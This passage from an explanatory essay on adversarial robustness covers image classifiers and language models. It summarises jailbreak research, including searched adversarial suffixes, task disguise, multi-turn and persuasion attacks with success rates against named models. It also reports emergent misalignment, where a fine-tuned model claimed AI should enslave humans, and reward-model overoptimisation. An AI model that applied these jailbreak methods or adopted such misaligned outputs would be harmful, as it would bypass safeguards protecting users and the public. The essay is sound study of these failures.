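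Tanay and Griffin propose that real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of possible images, and that the boundary between two classes can tilt until it lies close to the sheet. Petersen and Zech's textbook gives a simple example. Suppose every real input is a pair (a, 0), with a between −1 and 1, and the correct class depends only on whether a is positive. A classifier that takes any pair (a, b) and checks the sign of 0.01a + 0.99b gets every real input right, because b is always zero. At the input (1, 0) its score is 0.01. Lowering b by 0.011 makes the score negative, although the true boundary is one unit away. Tests on real inputs would not reveal this, because b never varies among them.

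Other explanations compete with these two. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) describes one in which the boundary between classes stops moving once the network classifies its training images correctly, and so may stay close to them. The reading-group slides make the related point that even ten million training images leave large gaps in a space with so many dimensions, and training for accuracy on similar images doesn't require any particular behaviour in the gaps.

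These accounts are partly compatible, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that theirs doesn't explain every error. It does explain how weights that each look harmless can together produce a steep slope. An engineer can measure the few features of a cylinder that matter most, but an image classifier may have 150,528 inputs that each matter slightly. This doesn't settle whether an accurate classifier could avoid the problem.

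### The same image fools several networks

Perturbations made to fool one network can also fool another, so a second network may not be a reliable check on the first. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves and training networks on each. Perturbations of about 0.06 made for one network caused 5.9% errors in a network of the same design trained on the other half, modestly more than the 2.4% caused by random noise of about the same size. When the perturbations were enlarged to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. The enlarged perturbations caused 98% errors in a network of a different design trained on the same half as the first.

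Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that this transfer happens because networks trained for the same task learn roughly the same weights, and so are sensitive in roughly the same directions. When the maxout network and a simple linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points. The pattern fits their explanation, but the explanation doesn't account for some of the shared errors.

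Transfer weakens a common safeguard against unreliable parts, which is to install several, because the same adversarial example can make them all fail. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. The group's error rate was 91.1% when the perturbations targeted all twelve networks and 87.9% when they targeted only one.

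Serban and colleagues report that adversarial examples made for a deep neural network can also fool kernel methods, a quite different family of learning programs. An attacker who can't inspect a system may therefore be able to make adversarial examples for it using a substitute.

### Physical objects

A perturbation of one brightness level might no longer fool a classifier if the lighting or camera angle changes. Attackers in the physical world avoid this problem by making changes that are easy to see. Bastounis and colleagues cite studies in which coin-sized printed stickers on objects, A4 sheets attached to clothing and specially coloured spectacles misled image recognition systems. Their survey mentions these studies only briefly and gives no success rates, so it is evidence that such attacks can work, but not of how often they do.

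A person would notice a sticker, unlike the small changes in the 2013 experiments. Often that doesn't matter, because an attacker has no reason to hide the change if nobody is checking the pictures. Serban and colleagues point out that a machine can't distinguish small perturbations from large ones, so both can be equally serious for security.

Stickers also show a weakness of the L-infinity distance. A sticker that covers 1% of a 224 by 224 photograph alters only about 500 pixels, but it may change some of them from black to full brightness, which gives the change an L-infinity size of 1, the largest possible. A guarantee against changes of a few brightness levels in every pixel would not cover the sticker. It also would not cover smooth deformations of an image, which Petersen and Zech note can produce adversarial examples.

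Pixel distances can also mislead in the other direction. The reading-group slides discuss images that look like static or abstract patterns to people but that networks assign to familiar classes with at least 99.6% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues got a similar result without any search, by feeding random noise to a maxout network trained on digits. The network gave some digit a probability above one half 98.35% of the time. The weight an engineer measures is the same weight that acts on a beam, but the similarities people see between pictures don't appear to match the ones networks respond to.

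### Newer evidence

Networks newer than AlexNet have the same problem. In their survey, Bastounis and colleagues show a photograph of a peacock that a modern convolutional network labels correctly. After an invisible perturbation, the network labels it a scorpion, and they obtain the labels Rottweiler and toaster in the same way. They say that they did not pick unusual cases, and that experiments suggest all convolutional networks are vulnerable and almost any image can be perturbed to fool them.

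That broad claim is about convolutional networks, the family to which AlexNet belongs. Many current systems that accept both pictures and text use other designs, and evidence about convolutional networks doesn't establish a perturbation size or an error rate for them. For convolutional classifiers, the survey treats the vulnerability as an open problem with legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against people who exploit their weaknesses, and Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such resilience has so far proved elusive.

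## Does the behaviour of language models change gradually?

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. From these embeddings it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so each choice in a reply depends on the choices before it.

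A language model's probabilities are a continuous function of its embeddings, for the same reason that an image classifier's scores are a continuous function of its pixels. But the model's input is text, and a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. For example, "two" can't be moved a small step towards "ten".

### What counts as a small change to a text

Suppose a label reads "Take two tablets a day". Replacing "two" with "ten" changes only one word but could kill somebody, while rewording the label as "The daily dose is a pair of tablets" changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning.

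Edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another, therefore ranks these two changes in the wrong order. It also makes continuity uninformative, because every model is continuous under it, even one whose answers bear no relation to the questions. Two different texts are always at least one edit apart, so a δ of half an edit always satisfies the definition.

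A Lipschitz constant can still be defined for a language model, as a bound on how much one edit to the text can change the probability of an answer. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.99 and counts as failing if that probability drops below 0.5, which leaves a reserve of 0.49. A bound of 1 per edit always holds, because a probability can't change by more than 1, but it gives a safe distance of only 0.49 edits, which is less than a single edit. To guarantee safety against 20 edits, the bound would have to be at most 0.0245, or about two and a half percentage points per edit. If that limit held for every answer and every text, adding the word "not" would barely change the model's answers, even where it reversed the meaning of the text.

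Distance between embeddings suits the mathematics better, because embeddings can change by tiny amounts. But almost every point between two embeddings corresponds to no token, so a guarantee for a small region around a prompt may not cover any other text that a user could type. Words with opposite meanings, such as "increase" and "decrease", can also have similar embeddings because they appear in similar sentences.

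People mostly care about distance in meaning, which has no agreed formula, so researchers use rules or judges instead. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that treats two prompts as equivalent if they differ only in such things as spacing, separators, capital letters and the numbering of options. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreaks, set no limit on how far an attacker may rewrite a request. An attack succeeds if a judge decides that the reply fulfils the original harmful request. Threat models for text therefore tend to list permitted methods, whereas those for images usually set a maximum perturbation size. Researchers who want a mathematical certificate for text must first choose a distance measure.

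### Changes of format

Sclar and colleagues used their grammar to measure how much formatting changes that preserve meaning affect accuracy. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the worked examples and questions the same. For each task they subtracted a model's accuracy under its worst format from its accuracy under its best.

The median difference was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. On that task, the model must have answered at least 76% of the questions correctly in one format and incorrectly in the other. Ten formats are a small sample, so the true differences are probably larger. Bigger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, across 320 formats, the median difference was 6.4 points and the largest was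 56.

A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, it trailed by at least two points in another format about 14% of the time.

These models are old, and part of the effect may come from how researchers mark the answers. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested newer GPT and Gemini models with twelve prompt templates. They attribute much of the apparent sensitivity to marking schemes that compare the probabilities of the permitted answers or require exact wording, and they found much less variation when another language model judged whether each answer was correct. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared probabilities, so the criticism applies to their 76-point difference. A current chatbot is unlikely to show differences that large. Still, nobody was trying to make the older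 models fail, and the changes to the prompts carried no meaning.

### Suffixes that a search can find

An attacker can choose which change to make. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for jailbreak suffixes, which are texts added after a request to make a language model comply when it would otherwise have refused. They kept the harmful request fixed and varied only the 20 tokens of the suffix. They looked for a suffix that made the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, on the theory that it would then go on to comply.

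With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of that length, far too many to try. The researchers used the gradients of two open models to guide the search. One suffix developed on 25 harmful requests then worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B. The figure for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat was 84%.

The same 20 tokens exceeded the margin of almost every request, including new ones, so the attack can't depend on a separate, obscure weak spot in each prompt.

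The suffixes also worked on commercial models that had played no part in the search. Zou and colleagues tried 388 harmful requests on each, with these results:

| Model | Request alone | Best short suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

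The attack's success rate on PaLM 2 is inflated because the researchers collected eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. The attack succeeded far less often on Claude 2 than on the other models. The researchers suggest that GPT models may have been easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

Larger perturbations didn't always do more damage, so the assumption toxicologists make, that a larger dose does at least as much harm, fails here too. Joining three suffixes into one raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6%, but lowered it on GPT-4 from 29.1% to 24.2%, because GPT-4 more often asked what the user meant. Nearly all the requests that still failed on GPT-3.5 succeeded after one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each in ordinary language.

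### The first few tokens

The search targeted the start of the reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of its reply, which explains why the search works. Even a model without safety training tends to go on refusing if its reply opens with a refusal, and a safety-trained model often goes on to comply if its reply opens with agreement.

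Continuous probabilities can produce abrupt behaviour. Suppose a reply to a harmful request can begin in only two ways, with a refusal at 51% or with agreement at 49%, and the program always picks the likelier one. A shift of two percentage points then replaces a complete refusal with a complete answer. If the program instead picks at random according to the probabilities, the same shift raises the chance of a harmful answer from 49% to 51%. The share of harmful answers over many replies then changes gradually, although each reply is still either a refusal or an answer.

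The reserve to measure is therefore the probability of refusing, not whether the model refused on one occasion.

### Newer models

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models, the newest from 2025, using requests from a public collection called HarmBench. One attack, which relies on automated search, succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B. It succeeded at most 5% of the time on OpenAI's o1-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Max. Developers had evidently blocked at least some versions of the 2023 attack. A recent release date did not guarantee resistance, since Qwen3-235B also came out in 2025.

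Averaged over all 13 attacks, the success rate was 16.8% for o1-mini and 23.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These averages are a poor guide to a margin because some attacks succeeded much more often. An attack that disguises the request as a different task succeeded 68.5% of the time on o1-mini and 79.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same attack never worked on Qwen2.5-Max, but an attack spread over several turns of conversation succeeded 73% of the time on that model. For each of the ten models, at least one attack succeeded 64% of the time or more.

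Whether an attack succeeded could also depend on details of wording. Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts for each of twelve harmful questions and measured how consistently each attack worked. The attack that disguises the task worked with some versions of the same question and failed with others. Its standard deviation averaged 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.5 for an outcome that is either success or failure.

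The best evidence on more recent models comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco drew up 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety, and had another language model carry out the attacks. A fast automatic scorer picked out apparent successes. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed each one, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four rated the reply harmful.

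Franco compared attacks that adapt to the model's replies with fixed disguises, such as encoding the request's letters or splitting the request into pieces. The fixed disguises succeeded in only 0.17% of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of the same number on Fable 5. An adaptive search, which tries several versions of a prompt and develops the promising ones, succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1, usually within a step or two.

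These results suggest that edit distance is a poor measure of how much a change to a request will affect a model's behaviour. Encoding a request can change every character and have almost no effect on whether the model complies, while giving a new reason for asking, in plain English, may be enough to make it comply. Franco concludes that the remaining weakness is in how the models respond to context, so a filter that looks for odd strings of characters would miss it.

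The most surprising result came from persuasion, in which the attacker rewrites the request once, using some persuasive strategy, and gets no feedback. This worked on 3.0% of requests to Opus 4.8, 0.4% to Fable 5 and 7.6% to Fable 5.1. The success rate rose about eighteenfold from Fable 5 to its direct successor, Fable 5.1. Franco tested the fixed disguises only on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, where they almost always failed.

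The comparison between versions is flawed, as Franco acknowledges, because a different model carried out the attacks on Fable 5.1 and may have been better at persuading. Franco replies that a better attacker should have succeeded more often with every kind of attack. Among prompts that got any reply, adaptive search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, a far smaller rise than the one for persuasion. A real change in the model is therefore likely, but measuring its size would require rerunning the tests on Fable 5 with the new attacker.

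The absolute rates are less certain than they look. The strictest of the five judges confirmed 20% of the apparent successes and the most lenient 66.5%. If all five had to agree, the combined rate for search and persuasion on Fable 5.1 would fall from 8.2% to 4.1%. Nobody has checked the verdicts by hand on a large scale. The true rates could also be higher, because the judges never saw successes that the first scorer missed. Franco tested the models without the filters and monitoring that companies may add, which would probably lower the rates in practice.

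### Abrupt changes from training

The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 raises the separate question of whether a model's behaviour changes gradually as training alters its weights. Small changes to weights can affect behaviour as much as small changes to a prompt.

Betley and colleagues (2025) give the best-known example in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws without telling the user. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so on those questions.

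The control experiment used the same kind of insecure code, but the user in the examples requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour did not appear, so a difference in the stated reason for the code was enough to change how the model behaved on other topics. A developer who measured the size of the training change by the number of examples or topics would have had no warning of the misbehaviour.

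This shows that a narrow change can have broad effects, but it doesn't show that the effects arrive suddenly. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied the timing in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They reproduced the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights and found that what the model was learning changed abruptly, with a matching change in its behaviour.

Claims about sudden change depend heavily on how ability is measured. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, summarise an argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that many apparent jumps in ability come from pass-or-fail scoring. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 80% to 95%. The chance of passing then rises from 11% to 60% without any abrupt change inside the model.

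Hong and Hong report that the words a small model produced shifted suddenly while it was learning from Shakespeare, and the usual measure of training error didn't show the shift. The model had only 3.6 million weights, so the result is weak evidence about commercial systems. The scoring argument is more useful, but it offers limited reassurance about safety, because a model that changes smoothly can still cross the threshold at which it gives a user a harmful answer.

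### Evidence that most changes do little

Language models plainly don't change their behaviour sharply with every change of wording, and they would be useless if they did. Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, tested for smoothness because they needed some of it for a method of choosing tokens. They added small random changes to the embeddings of prompts and measured the shift in next-token probabilities by total variation, which is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of tokens.

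They also measured how much the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a fixed continuation changed, using 100 prompts from collections of mathematics, programming and science problems. For each unit of total variation, it changed by about 0.04 on average and by no more than about 1.5 in 95% of cases. In a related test on a small Llama model, the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, also changed little when the probabilities changed little.

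These ratios compare one output with another, not an output with an input, so they don't give the slope needed to calculate a safe distance. Evans and colleagues also say that paraphrases have only modest effects, but the test they cite used random noise, not reworded sentences. Their mathematical argument for the stability of entropy uses Pinsker's inequality in the wrong direction, which leaves only the measurements as support. The measurements are still reasonable evidence that a typical small disturbance has a small effect.

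That is compatible with everything the attackers found. A prompt of 20 tokens with 3,000 numbers in each embedding has 60,000 numbers. If the reserve changes almost linearly near the prompt, a typical random perturbation changes it by about 1/√60,000, or 1/245, as much as a perturbation of the same L2 length in the steepest direction. The chance that a random perturbation has at least half the greatest possible effect is less than one in 10^3,000. An engineer who tested only random noise could therefore conclude that the slope was a hundred times gentler than it is, however long the testing went on.

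Attackers who can only type tokens can't follow the steepest direction exactly, but they have many texts to choose from. If one suffix in a trillion worked on some model, 10^78 suffixes of 20 tokens would work. A tester who tried a million at random would have about a one in a million chance of finding one. A model can therefore do very well on average over ordinary prompts even though a guided search quickly finds a suffix that works.

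### Long prompts

Intuitively, a single word should matter less in a long document than in a short question. Recent theoretical work makes this precise for transformers, the design behind most current language models. Transformers combine information from different tokens using a mechanism called attention.

Furuya, de Hoop and Lassas (2025), in *Transformers through the lens of support-preserving maps between measures*, treat a prompt as a cloud of points. Each token's embedding is one point, and all n points carry equal weight. The distance between two prompts of the same length is

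d(x, x′) = the minimum, over all ways of pairing the tokens, of (1/n) × Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

where each x′ᵢ is the partner of xᵢ. In other words, it is the average distance that the points must travel to turn one cloud into the other. Mathematicians call it the 1-Wasserstein distance. As it stands it ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are the same cloud unless each point also records the token's position.

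If one token in a prompt of n tokens moves by a distance of 1 and the others stay put, the prompt moves by at most 1/n, which is 0.05 for 20 tokens and 0.0001 for 10,000. In their main theorem, Furuya and colleagues identify which continuous maps between clouds are the kind a transformer computes, where each point moves in a way that depends continuously on the whole cloud. They also give the condition for that dependence to have a Lipschitz constant L. If L exists, moving one token by a distance of 1 can shift the output for the other tokens by at most L/n.

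Long prompts would then have a large margin against small edits if L were modest. The theorem doesn't give a value of L for any real model, and there is good reason to expect it to be large. Suppose a contract of 10,000 tokens contains a single "not" that decides whether a payment is due. If removing it correctly moves the probability of "yes" from 0.1 to 0.9, L must be at least 0.8/0.0001, or 8,000. The sensitivity that lets a model respond correctly to one crucial word in a long document also means it can react strongly to a malicious word.

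Some evidence suggests that the influence of a prompt fades as more text follows it. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, compared pairs of prompts that differed in one word, in phrasing, in language or entirely. The same passage of text followed both prompts in a pair, so any remaining difference in the model's internal numbers had to come from the prompt. In trained models, beyond the first layers, this difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was between 0.55 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, the difference after 1,024 tokens is about 8% of what it was after 16.

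Xiang, an independent researcher, also proves that the difference must eventually fade almost as fast as 1/t if there is a limit to how strongly attention can favour one token over another. But the bound is only informative when t is much larger than P × e^Δ, where P is the length of the prompt and Δ describes that limit. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a Δ of 10, P × e^Δ is about 440,000 tokens, and Xiang's measurements stop at around 2,000.

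This kind of fading gives little protection against a jailbreak suffix. The suffix sits at the end of the user's request, just before the reply, and only has to influence the reply's first few tokens. After that, the model is continuing a reply that begins with an agreement to help, so the suffix's influence can fade without changing the outcome.

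## Does this matter if nobody is attacking?

Engineers design bridges to withstand lorries, wind and floods, but not saboteurs with explosives. It seems unfair, then, to judge a neural network by the worst perturbation that a computer can find. Such a perturbation has to line up with the network's weights across thousands of inputs at once, and dust on a lens or grain in a photograph almost never does that.

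One experiment gives this objection some support. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used a visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. When they approximated training on unlimited data, the network's ordinary errors fell close to that boundary, on images that people also find difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes, but about 90% of them disappeared when the search for them was limited to the kind of images that the task ordinarily produces.

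### The attacker who knocks over the sign

Even real attackers may have little use for tiny perturbations. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed the literature on defences and found well over fifty papers with much the same threat model, in which the attacker receives a random image, may change it by a small amount in some norm, and wins if the classifier gets it wrong. They also looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could see, but found no compelling example.

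The usual example in these papers is a stop sign altered subtly so that self-driving cars misread it. This takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual software. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Designers have to handle missing signs anyway, because the wind can blow signs down. Similarly, people who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen to avoid detection, since their viewers will put up with obvious changes.

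An attacker may succeed by submitting unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". Many defences against small perturbations make this attack easier, because they raise the error rate on unaltered images. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one such defence was worth having only if the kind of attacker it was designed to stop was present at least 7.1% of the time.

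This criticism doesn't show that networks are safe. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for MNIST digits, which other researchers had failed to break within its own threat model. The defended network failed every time when they altered only the background of each image, leaving the digit readable. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the network, and this caused an error after a median of six attempts. A stray pen stroke could cause the same kind of error.

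Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors' suggestion in the paper that a classifier which errs over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. He replied that volume is mostly irrelevant. The frequency of errors matters in ordinary use, and it can differ greatly from how easily somebody can find and repeat them, which is what matters for security.

### Why random tests miss the danger

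Random noise in a prompt usually has far less effect than the worst perturbation of the same length, and a linear score shows why. Write d for the number of inputs and ‖w‖ for the Euclidean length of the list of weights. A perturbation of L2 length r changes the score by

r × ‖w‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the perturbation and the steepest direction. The worst perturbation has cos θ = 1. For a random one, the cosines with d perpendicular directions have squares that add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and a typical cosine is about 1/√d. For a photograph with 150,528 inputs, √d is 388. A random perturbation is therefore about 388 times weaker than the worst one of the same length.

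Deep networks have curved boundaries, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the same scaling holds if the boundary is flat enough near the image. Such a network can tolerate a lot of random noise even when the image is right beside the boundary. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to other disturbances, including rounded pixel values.

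That protects anyone who faces only random noise, but even a very limited search removes much of the protection. Fawzi and colleagues considered a search confined to m randomly chosen directions out of d. The shortest perturbation it can find that causes an error is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest in any direction. With 1% of the directions, it is ten times as long. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, the measured lengths averaged 4% above this prediction. Its inputs have 150,528 directions, so the factor falls from 388 for one direction to about 123 for ten. A process that is almost entirely random can therefore be much more dangerous than noise if it selects for errors even slightly.

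Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, relate the error rate under noise to the distance of the nearest error. Suppose we add an independent random amount to every input, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters, and this part is also normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a share p of the noisy images end up across the boundary, its distance from the original image must be

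distance = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − p) is the normal quantile, the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability p. For p = 1% it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 from the image. The typical noise vector has length σ√d, or about 39 for our photograph. If the network misclassifies 1% of noisy images, there is an error about 167 times closer to the original than a typical noisy image is.

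A network can also have a perfect test record and still have an error nearby. The search on AlexNet found errors at an average distance of about 2.5. If the boundary were flat and 2.5 away, noise with σ = 0.1 would cross it about once in 10^137 trials. In practice a tester would never see an error, even though every noise vector would be about fifteen times as long as the distance to the nearest error.

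Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on several image classifiers by comparing the noise level that produced a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error they could find. For most images, the distance was close to the prediction. For one photograph, the classifier labeled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", so the formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But when they searched for any wrong answer, they found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted from the poodle rate.

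They also use a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which needs no assumption about the boundary's shape. If a classifier gets a share p of the noisy images wrong, with p below one half, then at least half of the noisy images are within σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − p) of an error. The theorem applies to the noisy images, not the clean original, but it still means that removing small adversarial perturbations of noisy images requires nearly eliminating ordinary errors on them.

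Errors on noisy images are a problem even without an attacker. Ford and colleagues describe a classifier, trained on noisy photographs, that labelled 57% of very noisy images correctly, but only 10% of the same images after ordinary file compression. It recognised a space shuttle with 99% confidence before compression and labelled it a submarine afterwards, though a person would struggle to see any difference between the two pictures. Small changes can therefore do harm by chance, at least for images that are already in bad condition.

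Random tests still have some use. Several published defences made errors harder for a search program to find without making them rarer or farther from the original input. Ford and colleagues found that none of these defences improved accuracy under noise, so a quick random test could have exposed them.

### An optimiser can do an attacker's work

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, answer the objection differently. They point out that a search for errors can happen without an attacker. Suppose a company trains a network to predict how highly people would rate a business plan, then has a program write a million plans and keep the one with the highest score. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the network overrates it. Choosing the highest score favors both kinds of plan, so the program is in effect searching for the network's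 errors, even though nobody intended it to.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an evaluator that is right about nearly all the actions it is normally given may be unsafe as the target of an enormous search, because the search will reach actions unlike any in the evaluator's training data. The essay's title comes from a 2018 exchange between two alignment researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected ordinary training to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns, and thought that more computing power alone would not remove them. Paul Christiano guessed that a large enough network with enough data could probably become robust through adversarial training.

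The essay cautiously favours Christiano's view. Its main evidence is an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who used networks trained to resist perturbations. Changes to a photograph that fooled these networks also changed what people reported seeing, but random changes of the same size did not. Human vision apparently shares the networks' remaining weak points.

That is encouraging for image classifiers, but a reply to the essay explains why it may not carry over to an evaluator of actions. Adversarial training needs a rule for which changes are allowed, and it usually assumes that every image close to a labelled one has the same label. Plans have no such rule, because changing one word could turn a good plan into a disaster. Developers could ask people to judge each new plan, but this is slow, and people can be fooled too.

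### What happens when a search targets a reward model

Reward models allow a direct test of this argument. A reward model is a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers train chatbots to produce answers that it scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when this training goes too far. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of the human. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to imitate its preferences. They then optimised answers against a proxy and recorded the large model's score as well.

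The simplest kind of optimisation they used was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy likes most. As n grew, the true score (the large model's) at first rose with the proxy's score and later fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score follows

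R = d × (α − β × d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. A similar formula, with log d in place of the second d, fitted the results of reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot's weights to raise its score.

This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting height at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at a thousand answers, it would take about fifty billion answers to cancel the whole benefit. The decline is much more gradual than the collapse of a thin cylinder, and a developer who could see the true score would have plenty of time to stop.

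The decline is still evidence about the proxy's errors. Suppose the proxy's score were the true score plus independent noise, each normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that the proxy scored 6 points above average would then have an expected true score 3 points above average. As the search got harder, the true score would fall further behind the proxy's score, but on average it would never decline. Gao and colleagues saw it decline, so they conclude that simple noise of this kind was not the only factor. A search that reached answers the proxy seriously misjudged would produce this pattern.

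The distance to the peak could be treated as a safety margin against too much optimisation, but KL divergence is an awkward unit for it. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, and Gao and colleagues warn that a tiny, well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence during training is a common safeguard, but in their experiments it only had the same effect as stopping early, though they suspect this result is sensitive to the settings. Finding the peak also requires the true score, which in practice means collecting new human judgements of the optimised answers, the work that reward models are meant to avoid.

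The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results from these methods when GPT-4 judged the answers. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall in quality.

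More data moves the limit only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has little left to gain and may do harm. By this rule, going from 300,000 comparisons to 300 million, a thousand times as many, would allow about 24% more improvement. Aouad and colleagues derive the rule from an idealised model in which the quality of one answer says nothing about the quality of another. Real reward models do generalise between similar answers, so one might expect them to do better. But the rule also fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a model with 70 billion weights, and explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

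These experiments support a modest version of the alignment researchers' argument. Ordinary optimisation, with no attacker, pushes a learned evaluator into a region where its scores are misleading. But the "true" score in Gao's and Aouad's experiments came from another network, and the harm was a worse answer to a question.

Game-playing programs give another reason to doubt that training alone can fix this. A commenter on the essay points out that KataGo, which learned Go mainly by playing against itself, is vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Self-play gives a program an opponent that can exploit its mistakes in every game, but it mostly reveals the mistakes that a copy of the program can exploit. The example counts against the idea that adversarial examples come only from training on a fixed collection of data. The comment gives no win rates and doesn't discuss defences, so it doesn't show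 how large the weakness is or how hard it would be to repair.

### Does security thinking apply to alignment?

Security engineers assume that an opponent will find any weakness within reach, so they take little comfort in a weakness being rare. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to alignment, with a powerful optimiser in place of the opponent.

Critics doubt that ordinary machine learning involves that kind of search. They argue that an image generator learns from many pictures and produces another like them, rather than searching for the strangest picture that would count as a face. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* mentions Katja Grace's observation that such programs draw realistic faces without anybody listing what a face contains. They include details, such as nostrils, that a programmer writing the rules by hand might forget. Commenters objected that generators were still bad at hands,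 and another replied that larger models had mostly solved this. On the critics' view, machine learning tolerates small errors well, so a slightly wrong idea of what people want may be good enough.

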